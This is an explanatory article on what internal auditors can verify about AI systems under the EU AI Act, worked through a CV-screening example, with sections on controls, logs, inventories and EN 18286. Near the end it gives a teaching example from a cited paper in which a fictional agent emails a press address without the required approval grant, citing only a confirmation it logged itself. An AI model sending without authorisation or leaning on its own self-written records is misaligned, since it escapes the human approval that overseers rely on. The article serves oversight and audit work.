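# What internal auditors can and cannot verify about AI systems under the EU AI Act

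## What does the AI Act ask of a company, and what does its internal auditor do?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a short list of AI practices, places detailed requirements on AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and places few requirements on most other AI. Both companies that develop AI systems and companies that only use them have duties under the Act. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most of these duties, and €35 million or 7% for a banned practice, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the law.

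A large company usually has internal auditors, who examine its activities independently of the managers who run them and report to the board. The board often asks them whether the company complies with a law. For many laws, they can answer from the company's records. Compliance with the AI Act is harder to check because some of its requirements concern how software behaves, and often nobody in the company wrote that software or can look inside it. So it matters which claims about an AI system internal auditors can verify, what evidence they need, and which claims they cannot settle.

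### Systems, roles and risk levels

The Act defines an AI system, in essence, as a machine-based system that infers from its input what to produce, such as a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the full definition. Inference distinguishes an AI system from software that only follows rules a person wrote. The definition therefore covers a system that learned from earlier applications what a promising candidate looks like, but not a script that discards every application without a driving licence.

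A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system professionally and under its own authority. The roles apply to each system separately, so a bank can be the provider of a credit model that its own staff built and the deployer of a chatbot that it bought. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. An employer may therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it if its recruiters use an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs.

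The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Most of its requirements apply to the next level, high-risk systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to transparency duties, and the rest are subject to none.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, including recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, for instance on medical devices, and an AI system that serves as a safety component of such a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. Auditors usually rate likelihood and impact themselves, but here legislators have done most of the rating in advance. The European Confederation of Institutes of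 Internal Auditing (ECIIA) makes this point in *The AI Act* (2025), a guide hosted by the French institute, IFACI. A provider can still conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must then document that assessment and register the system.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their systems. These are usually large language models. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce wider risks. When a vendor builds such a model into a recruitment product, the product is the AI system and the vendor is its provider.

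### The duties

Most of the requirements for a high-risk system fall on its provider:

- Article 9: run a risk management system throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: train, validate and test the system on data that meet quality criteria, and examine the data for bias.
- Article 11: draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date.
- Article 12: build the system so that it records events automatically.
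- Article 13: give deployers instructions for use, including the system's known limits.
- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.
- Article 15: achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17: run a quality management system that holds all of this together.

Deployers have a shorter list:

- Article 26: use the system as the instructions direct, under competent human oversight, and monitor it.
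- Article 27: in certain cases, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

Article 26 will be the main text for an auditor at a company that buys its AI. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer whose Annex III system helps make decisions about people must tell those people. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

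Two of these duties depend on what the deployer controls. It must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and it is responsible for the quality of input data only to the extent that it controls that data. If the vendor hosts the software and stores the logs, the deployer may have no logs to keep, so an auditor has to find out who holds the logs before asking whether the deployer kept them.

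According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. An ordinary private employer does not have to do one for its recruitment software.

### Who checks a system before it is sold

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process the Act calls conformity assessment. For biometric systems, the provider may do the assessment itself only if it has fully applied European standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to do these assessments. AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I follows the procedure in the relevant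 law.

For every other Annex III use, including recruitment, the provider assesses itself. This procedure is called "internal control" and, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then verifies that its design and development process, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

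The CE marking on CV-screening software thus records the vendor's own judgment that its product complies. That has some value, since the vendor takes legal responsibility for the declaration. But the vendor can apply the marking without any outside review, so an auditor who files it as proof of compliance is relying on an interested party's statement. The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for these uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies exist.

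### What applies now, and what applies later

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready in time. Legislators therefore postponed the duties in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

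| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices; duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers (until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market) |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
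| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

In December 2026, an employer already has to support its staff's AI literacy and must not use emotion recognition at work. Data protection and discrimination law also still apply. An auditor who reports on Article 26 before December 2027 is reporting on readiness and should tell the board so.

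Even after that date, under the amended Article 111, the Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. The rule goes by when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so a vendor can keep selling an unchanged older product to new customers without meeting the new requirements. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Whether Article 26 binds a given employer can therefore depend on the product's first date of sale and its later design changes, neither of which is likely to appear in the employer's own files.

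The amendment also changed what an auditor has to look for on AI literacy. The original Article 4 required companies to ensure a sufficient level of it. The new version requires measures to support its development, and the European Parliament and Council added that companies need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. This weaker duty is much easier to audit, because attendance records can show that a company ran courses but were never good evidence that staff had learned enough. The ECIIA's guide predates the change and still lists the old wording and dates, so a department that based its checklist on the guide needs to correct it.

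### What internal audit is

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global body, sets the rules that most internal auditors follow. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in effect since January 2025, describe the work as giving the board and management independent and objective assurance and advice. "Independent" here means independent of management. The head of internal audit reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, and the board approves internal audit's mandate and has a say in appointing and removing its head. Although this makes the auditors independent of the recruitment department, they are hardly independent of the company, because it still employs them.

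The IIA's Three Lines Model of 2020 describes the internal auditor's place in a company. The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and manage its risks. The second is the specialists who support and challenge them, such as compliance officers, risk managers and data protection staff. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two. With recruitment software, for example, the recruiters use the system and review its output, a compliance team writes the AI policy and keeps the list of AI systems, and the internal auditor examines whether the recruiters follow the policy and whether the list is accurate.

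The Three Lines Model also implies that auditors should not do work they will later check, and it makes management responsible for implementation. The ECIIA's guide doesn't quite fit this, because it tells internal auditors that they "must ensure" that the organisation implements the Act's requirements. In a small department, an auditor who has read the Act may be tempted to write the AI policy, because they may be the best person to do it. But the IIA's standards presume that auditors are less objective when they assess an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months.

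Notified bodies and external auditors also check companies under the Act, but their work differs from the internal auditor's. A notified body follows the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page to examine a provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it continues to monitor the quality system. It does not examine how a particular employer uses the product. An external auditor works for a separate firm and gives an opinion that investors, customers or other outsiders may rely on.

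A regulator has legal powers. For most employers this will be a national market surveillance authority. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, generally supervises the provider instead where the same company or group makes both the AI system and the general-purpose model inside it. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and they may order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. An internal auditor has wide access inside the company and none of these powers outside it. What a vendor shows the auditor depends on the contract and on what the vendor owes every deployer, chiefly the instructions for use. (The law gives authorities and notified bodies rights of access to models and data that it does not give to customers.)

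The provisions of the Act that matter most here give internal audit no role. Article 3 lists the "operators" who have duties, from providers and deployers to importers and distributors, and internal auditors are not among them. Articles 26, 27 and 43 do not mention them either. The 2026 amendment mentions auditors, but it means outside auditors and those of national authorities, whom the AI Office may appoint to help it. The "internal control" in Annex VI is the provider's assessment of its own product, and the provider need not involve its internal audit department. An internal audit report therefore does not fulfil any of these duties, but the board can use it to judge how far to believe what management reports.

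### Criteria, evidence and assurance

Auditors use established terms for how much confidence someone can place in a statement. Many of these terms come from the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000), which governs outside accountants' assurance work on matters other than historical financial statements. Internal auditors follow the IIA's standards, which use similar ideas.

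Criteria are the benchmarks an auditor measures against. "Human oversight is adequate" does not work as a criterion because two auditors could look at the same department and disagree. "A named recruiter opened the CV and recorded a decision before the rejection went out" is much better. The Act's wording is often closer to the vague version. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data without setting a figure for either. European standards, such as EN 18286 on quality management, should supply some of the missing detail. Until they do, the company has to write its own criteria, and the auditor has to judge whether they accurately reflect the law.

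Evidence is the information an auditor bases a conclusion on, and it must be sufficient, relevant and reliable. Evidence about an AI system can come from a control or a test. A control is an organisational safeguard that leaves records, such as an approval step, a policy or a review. A test measures how the system behaves under stated conditions. A signed approval form, for example, shows that somebody approved the system, but not how often the system is wrong.

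The IIA's standards let internal auditors give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the company did what it reported in all material respects. This level of assurance is high but not absolute. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that they found nothing to suggest that the company failed to do what it reported in all material respects.

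The level of assurance an auditor can give depends on the available evidence as well as the auditor's effort. If the records needed to settle a question were never made, or a vendor will not release them, more work will not help. ISAE 3000 treats this as a scope limitation and requires the auditor to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. An auditor can be just as open about the limits of the evidence for a single claim about an AI system. The claim is supported if the evidence establishes it, contradicted if the evidence refutes it, and undecidable if the evidence does neither. An auditor who reports an undecidable claim as supported misleads the board.

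### How well equipped are the auditors?

The ECIIA advises that, at a high level, internal audit can treat the Act as "a compliance project like any other", but its own survey gives some reason to doubt this. Between July and October 2024, it surveyed internal auditors at just over 40 companies. Of the audit functions, 70% had fewer than ten full-time staff and 48% had no specialist IT auditor. Of the respondents, 56% rated their understanding of the Act as low, although 71% said they had a good or fair understanding of how to audit AI. Most expected to close the gap by training existing staff, and only 14% were hiring to do so.

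These figures are a rough indication at best. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way on the 48%, and nothing suggests that this sample was random. Financial companies, which tend to have larger audit departments than most, made up 39% of it. About 30% of the companies had no operations in Europe. The auditors also answered before any part of the Act applied, so their knowledge of it has probably improved since. The number of IT specialists, which matters most for testing a system's behaviour, changes more slowly.

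### A CV-screening system and eight claims about it

Suppose a private company with many job applicants buys a system to screen CVs. The vendor built the system on a general-purpose language model, which it rents from a third company. The system reads each CV, compares it with the job description, scores the applicant, and suggests whom to invite and whom to reject. Recruiters make the final decision. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Assume the product first went on the market after 2 December 2027, so the Act's duties apply in full.

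The system is high-risk even though recruiters have the final say. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes almost exactly this case, in which a tool scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. Because the scores are a primary input to the decision, the tool falls under Annex III. The Commission exempts a system that only organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search, though the two products could look similar on an invoice.

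The employer's management makes eight claims about the system to its board, and the internal auditor has to say which of them hold.

- The system is in the company's AI inventory, with the correct classification. The ECIIA recommends such an inventory, but Article 26 does not require a private employer to keep one.
- A person reviews every rejection. This is the company's own promise, and it goes further than Article 26, which requires competent oversight but does not mention each decision.
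- The logs record all events. Articles 12 and 26 are the relevant ones.
- The system is accurate. Article 15 puts this duty on the vendor, while the employer bears the cost of the errors.
- It does not discriminate. The 2026 amendment lets deployers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias, but it does not oblige them to look.
- The reasons that it gives for a score are the true ones. This matters because applicants can demand an explanation of individual decisions under Article 86, as Eduverse notes.
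- Its training data were suitable, as Article 10 requires of the vendor.
- It is still the system that the vendor assessed. After a substantial modification, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment.

The evidence for these claims is split among three companies. The employer has its inventory, its recruiters' decisions and perhaps the logs. The vendor has the technical documentation and the results of its own tests. Much of the training data belongs to the company that developed the language model, and the employer has no contract with that company.

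## Which claims can be settled from the organisation's own records?

An auditor judging the eight claims will start with the employer's own records, because they are easy to obtain and no vendor has to agree to release them. These records are evidence about controls, meaning they can show whether people in the company did what a policy or a law required.

### Existence, design and operation

Suppose the employer requires its head of compliance to sign an approval form before any AI system goes live. The auditor checks whether this control exists, whether its design fits the risk, and whether staff followed it throughout the period under audit.

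The auditor can easily check that a control exists by looking for a policy that management has approved, the form, and the name of the person who signs it.

To judge the design, the auditor compares the control with the risk. If purchasing staff send out the form whenever a department orders software, the control will catch a paid CV-screening product but miss a recruiter who pastes CVs into a free chatbot, because nobody orders the chatbot. The useful records are the risk register, the written procedure and the notes of a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one real case from start to finish. These records supply the facts, but two competent auditors could still disagree about whether the design is good enough.

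Checking whether the control operated in practice takes the most work. The auditor obtains a list of the AI systems that went live during the year and checks that each has a form signed before its start date. The list should come from someone outside the compliance team, such as the IT department, because the compliance team's list will omit any system that bypassed the team.

A company with thirty AI systems can check every form. But some controls, such as a recruiter's recorded decision on each applicant, operate thousands of times a year, so the auditor has to sample. If recruiters skipped the step in 5% of cases, a random sample of 25 would contain no skipped case about 28% of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). With a sample of 60, the chance of finding none falls to about 5%.

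An auditor who has read the policy and reports that "a control is in place" has checked only that the control exists. The board will probably take this to mean that the control works. The report should therefore state what the auditor checked and for what period.

The duties for recruitment systems start only in December 2027, so an auditor may not yet have a period of operation to examine. In 2026, the auditor can still report that the employer has written an oversight procedure and that its design looks sound.

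### How much of the Act concerns controls?

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at public research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, is the most detailed attempt to sort the Act's requirements into controls and tests. It starts from eleven groups of requirements. Seven follow the principles in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, such as human oversight and transparency. The paper adds quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping because the guidelines cover these only in part. It splits the groups into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 verification activities, mostly taken from international standards, data protection law and an audit manual by ISACA, the association of IT auditors.

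The tables label each activity as a control or a test, and a count gives 53 controls and 13 tests. Five of the tests cover technical robustness, and none cover human oversight, accountability, quality management or record-keeping.

At face value, then, about four-fifths of the checking is work that internal auditors already know how to do. That would be a comforting result for a department without an IT specialist, but the count can't bear much weight. An activity counts once whether it takes an hour or three months, and the researchers do not present the list as exhaustive. Accuracy, which matters a great deal to an employer, has one activity of its own: a review of whether the system's confidence scores match its performance. (Another activity, under technical documentation, covers the provider's file of validation evidence.)

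Some of the labels are also doubtful. Buscemi and colleagues label "manual override" a control, which the auditor checks by confirming that a person can take over the system at any time while it operates. A manual may describe the override and a permissions table may list who can use it, but somebody has to use it while the system is running to find out whether it works. In the CV example, a recruiter would try to stop a batch of applications halfway through, and to reverse a suggested rejection before the email is sent. Accessibility is also labelled a control, but an auditor would check it by opening the product with a screen reader.

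By contrast, an auditor can complete several of the "tests" without testing anything. For red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find weaknesses, the auditor examines whether such testing takes place. For fairness, the auditor verifies that someone applies fairness metrics across protected groups. A dated report is enough for either, even if the results in it are terrible.

It is safer to ask whether the records would be different if the claim were false than to rely on the labels. Training records would probably show that recruiters had never been trained, but the manual would be the same even if the override button did nothing.

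The paper's one case study illustrates the difference between a control existing and a control operating. The researchers are working with the Swedish manufacturer Scania to analyse an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. For manual override, they record that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions during development, although the activity concerns operation. Some entries describe completed work, such as trials under heavy simulated traffic. Others are instructions, for example to maintain version control, or plans for future vehicles. That is reasonable for a system still under analysis, but no entry gives a period over which a control operated, so an auditor could not use the table as evidence of operation.

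### Duties that leave a record

Records are most useful to auditors when the duty itself is to write, keep or send something, especially by a fixed date. The table lists the main duties of this kind, except for system classification and the vendor's quality management system, which need more discussion.

| Duty | Record | Decision rule | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep documents for ten years (provider, Article 18) | Technical documentation, quality system documents, declaration of conformity, archive settings | Staff can retrieve each document, and no setting deletes it early | That the contents are true |
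| Keep logs for at least six months (provider, Article 19; deployer, Article 26) | Log files, deletion settings | Logs exist for randomly chosen dates across the required period | That the logs contain every event |
| Assign competent overseers (deployer, Article 26) | Appointments, training records, system permissions | Each overseer had all three before handling a first case | That they use their own judgment |
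| Support AI literacy (both, Article 4) | Course material, attendance lists, list of AI users | Every group of users had training that suits its work | That anyone learned enough |
| Tell workers before use (employer, Article 26) | Dated notice, distribution list | The notice went to representatives and affected workers before first use | That the workers understood it |
| Report serious incidents (provider, Article 73) | Incident register, complaints, reports sent | The report went out within 15 days of awareness, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | That staff recognised every incident |

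**Documents and logs.** Article 18 requires providers to keep documents for ten years, and Article 19 requires them to keep logs for at least six months. The two rules are easy to confuse. Buscemi and colleagues, for example, place log retention under Article 18.

The ten years run from the day the system goes on the market or into service. If the vendor launches its CV-screening product in January 2028, the vendor, but not the employer using the product, must keep the file until January 2038. An auditor at the vendor in 2029 can establish that the documents exist and that the archive is set up not to delete them, which covers the control's existence and design. Nobody can know in 2029 whether the vendor will keep them for the full ten years.

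The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be longer because a rejected applicant may bring a claim after six months. Buscemi and colleagues pair retention with deletion, since data protection law restricts how long a company may keep personal data. An employer that keeps every applicant's log forever would pass the test in the table but might break that law. A better criterion gives both a minimum and a maximum period, with a written reason for each. The auditor can then check the system's settings against those periods, although the reasons remain open to argument.

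**Overseers and training.** The system's list of user accounts is usually a better starting point for checking training records than the personnel department's attendance list, which leaves out anyone who did not attend. For everyone who handled an application during the year, the auditor looks for an appointment, a course completed before that person's first case, and permission to change the system's recommendation. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority as well as competence, and a recruiter whose account cannot reverse a rejection lacks that authority even if the job description includes it.

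User accounts also reveal agency recruiters, who may not appear in the employer's training system. When the European Parliament and Council rewrote the AI literacy duty in 2026, they kept it for people who operate AI on a company's behalf as well as for its staff. They also kept the requirement to consider what staff already know, where they will use the system, and on whom. A generic online course on how chatbots work, the same for recruiters and warehouse staff, may therefore fail on design even if everyone completes it. The duty already applies, so an auditor can test its operation now.

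**Notice to workers.** To check that the notice came before first use, the auditor can compare its date with that of the first real application in the system's logs. The logs are better evidence than the project plan because pilots often start early. Checking the list of recipients takes some legal judgement, because Article 26 covers workers who will be subject to the system. In recruitment, these are mainly employees who apply for internal posts. The employer must also tell outside applicants, who would not see a notice on the staff intranet.

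Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a CV-screening system could count. Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The reporting period for a serious incident can start when the deployer becomes aware of it, even if the provider does not yet know. The Act therefore requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act does not define "immediately" as a number of days, so the deployer has to set one before anyone can audit the duty.

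The date of awareness is also the easiest one to get wrong. Suppose an applicant complains on 3 March that the system rejects everyone with a career break, and the legal department records a serious incident on 20 March. A report on 30 March is on time if the deadline runs from 20 March, but might be twelve days late if it runs from the complaint. An auditor should therefore read a sample of complaints as well as the register. An empty register is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the company may have failed to recognise an incident.

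The 2026 amendment kept the original Act's retention periods, deployer duties and incident deadlines (Articles 18, 19, 26 and 73). However, providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office now report serious incidents to that office. The vendor in the CV example rents its language model from an unrelated company, so it would normally report to a national authority instead.

The amendment also lets organisations that need a fundamental rights impact assessment reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment. An ordinary private employer does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment, so an auditor should not report a missing one as a breach. Data protection law may well require a data protection impact assessment for software that scores applicants, so that is the document to ask for.

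### The quality management standard

Article 17 requires the vendor to run a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its product, with people responsible for each. There are plenty of records to check, but "a quality management system" is a vague criterion to check them against. A European standard now provides a better one for this duty.

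CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, published EN 18286:2026 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything", and it should certainly help providers. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers management responsibility, staff competence, data management, testing, suppliers, changes to the system and incident reporting. A provider can build these into existing procedures, such as those it follows under the quality standard for medical devices. The draft applies only to providers, so an employer that only uses a product cannot cite EN 18286 as evidence of proper use.

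According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a product that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements only once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard. The authorities then have to show that the product falls short. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a regulation tracker, reports that the Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the trade site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

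The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. For EN 18286, these are Article 17(1), which lists the elements of a quality management system, and part of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but this does not extend the presumption to the Act's requirements in those areas. A quality system needs procedures for all of them, but a vendor can follow a sound procedure for testing accuracy and still sell an inaccurate product.

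Other standards, still at an earlier stage, should cover those requirements. CEN-CENELEC's risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), was a draft out for comment in May 2026, and its logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was still a draft in mid-2026. A vendor that announced in 2026 that its product "conforms to the harmonised standards for the AI Act" was claiming more than those standards could support.

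It is less clear whether EN 18286 requires internal audits. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, has a clause on them, and Buscemi and colleagues use it to list periodic audits among the checks for Article 17. Article 17 does not mention internal audits. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 has clauses on review, improvement and planning of changes, but none with internal audit in its title. The clause on review could still contain a requirement, and the final version may differ from the draft. A vendor's audit department should check the published standard before it tells the board whether its work is part of the quality system.

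Under the amendment, a quality system should be proportionate to the provider's size, and many small and medium-sized companies can meet some elements in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do. A thin set of procedures at a vendor with 40 staff may be lawful, provided that it still gives the protection the Act requires. The auditor therefore has to establish the vendor's size, and whether it belongs to a larger group, before deciding that something is missing.

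The vendor's own auditor can check compliance with most of Article 17 by comparing procedures with completed work. The auditor picks several product changes from the software repository and looks for the review, test report and approval that the procedure requires for each. The employer's auditor usually has only the vendor's statement that it follows the standard, or a certificate such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, whose value depends on what the certifier examined.

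### Is the system in the inventory, with the correct classification?

Management's first claim is that the company's AI inventory lists the CV-screening system and classifies it correctly. The auditor can check the entry in an afternoon by comparing it with the contract and with what a recruiter sees on screen. Both comparisons are necessary because the contract may describe a tool that "organises applications", while the screen shows a score out of 100 next to each name.

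The board will probably want to know more than whether one system is on a list. If the inventory omits half of the company's AI systems, nobody has classified them or assigned anyone to oversee them. To look for missing systems, the auditor has to start outside the inventory, from records that the compliance team does not write:

- The purchase ledger and company card statements, for payments to AI vendors.
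- Sign-in records, for tools that staff open with a work account.
- Network logs, for connections to well-known AI services.
- The register of personal data processing that data protection law requires.
- Release notes for software the company already owns, since a vendor can add an AI feature without sending a new invoice.

These records count as independent because the team under audit does not control them. The auditor should also ask a few recruiters to show how they handled last week's applications. This may reveal a chatbot that isn't in any ledger, although a recruiter who uses one on a private phone can easily leave it out.

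An auditor can roughly estimate how many AI systems are missing from both the company's inventory and the auditor's own search. Suppose the inventory lists 40 systems. The auditor searches without looking at it and finds 30, of which 24 are listed. The inventory thus lists 80% of the systems the auditor found. If it also lists 80% of all the company's systems, the company has about 50 (40 divided by 0.8). There are 46 systems in the inventory and search results combined, so about four are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by capturing, marking and recapturing animals.

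The estimate assumes that the search is no more likely to miss a system missing from the inventory than one listed there. In practice, a free tool that nobody registered will often be missing from both. The true number of systems is therefore likely higher than 50, and the auditor should present the estimate as a probable minimum.

An auditor can disprove the claim that the inventory is complete by finding one missing system, but no search can fully prove it. Management could instead make the narrower claim that the inventory includes every AI system in last year's purchase ledger or sign-in records, which an auditor can support or contradict. The board should then be told that this claim does not cover free tools on private accounts.

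The classification has two parts, the company's role and the level of risk. For the role, the auditor looks for signs of changes that turn a deployer into a provider: the company's own brand on the screening tool, a change record showing that the IT team altered how the tool scores people, or a department that ranks candidates with a general chatbot.

In that last case, the employer would need the chatbot vendor's help to meet its new duties. The amended Article 25 obliges an original provider to hand over documentation and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The auditor should look for such a clause in the terms of use.

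Records establish these facts, but whether the facts make a system high-risk is a legal judgment. Buscemi and colleagues include four steps towards a classification in their mapping, from describing the system to recording a justified decision, and they stress that no technical standard determines the answer. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft in June 2026, when the law firm Arthur Cox described them in *EU AI Act* (2026).

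The CV-screening system is fairly easy to classify because recruitment is an Annex III use. The exemption for systems without significant risk does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants from their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling. "High-risk, deployer" is the correct entry if the facts are as management describes them.

A harder case would be a cheaper product that only sorts CVs by job title and language, which its vendor considers exempt as a preparatory task. Since the 2026 amendment, the vendor's entry for such a product in the EU's public database no longer has to include a short summary of the reasons for the exemption. An employer can look up which exemption the vendor relied on but not why the vendor thought it applied. National authorities can request the vendor's full assessment, but a customer can see it only if the vendor agrees to share it.

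In a case like this, an internal auditor without legal training can verify that a qualified person made the classification, wrote down the reasons, and based them on how recruiters use the product today. If the written reasons assume that the tool only sorts CVs, but the recruiters' screens show scores, the auditor can report, without settling any question of law, that the classification rests on a false description. The auditor should not overrule the company's lawyers or certify that they are right.

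## When does a record prove what happened?

The checks described so far mostly compare one record with another and assume that both are accurate and complete. That assumption is reasonable for a course certificate but riskier for logs, because the software under audit often writes them. If a CV-screening system failed to log the applications it mishandled, the rest of its log would still look normal.

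*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets out a method for deciding in advance which records would settle a claim. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending emails or running programs. The CV-screening system only makes recommendations, but most of the method applies to any software that keeps its own log.

### What to fix before the check

A claim is auditable, in this method, when it specifies four things:

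- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. The auditor and management should agree on all four before anyone opens a log, because otherwise either side could adjust the claim to fit the log.

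Most of these are claims that every action of some kind followed a policy. Such a claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action, and each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the auditor also has to show that the file where the approval should be is complete.

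Zhao and colleagues adapted this from financial auditing. Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, an accountant asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence will be obtainable. Here the policy serves as the criteria and the records as the evidence. ISA 315, the standard on identifying risks of misstatement in accounts, distinguishes occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. An auditor tests occurrence by looking for outside confirmation of log entries, and tests completeness by starting with outside evidence of events and looking for the matching log entries.

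The method does not cover materiality, sampling or auditor independence, and its verdicts are not assurance opinions. The omission of sampling matters because an auditor who finds no problems in a sample of 60 rejections cannot support a claim about every rejection. If both sets of records are digital, the auditor can often match all of them instead of sampling.

### One claim and five sets of evidence

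Zhao and colleagues work through an example of a fictional firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. They created the records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the example illustrates the reasoning but contains no measurements.

The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email. An authorisation server, which other staff run, records each approval as a "grant". The two other records are the agent's own log and the delivery log of the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass. The auditable claim is narrower than the firm's, since it excludes emails without attachments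 and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient.

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. The configuration shows that the agent could email any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. It does not record any emails, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the claim about March is true. A screenshot of a settings page with "human approval" switched on has the same limitation.

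With all three logs, the auditor can check an individual email. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery four seconds later. All three logs have the same recipient and the same attachment hash, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. This email complied with the policy. To support the claim about March, the auditor needs the same result for every other email the claim covers.

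Another email went to a press address. According to the agent's log, a user confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the authorisation server's log has no grant for it. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this one email contradicts the claim. The chat confirmation does not change this, because the agent's own software wrote it. A draft internet standard on agent authorisation, which Zhao and colleagues quote, likewise says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The user may still have meant to send the email, so the contradiction shows only that the firm did not follow its policy.

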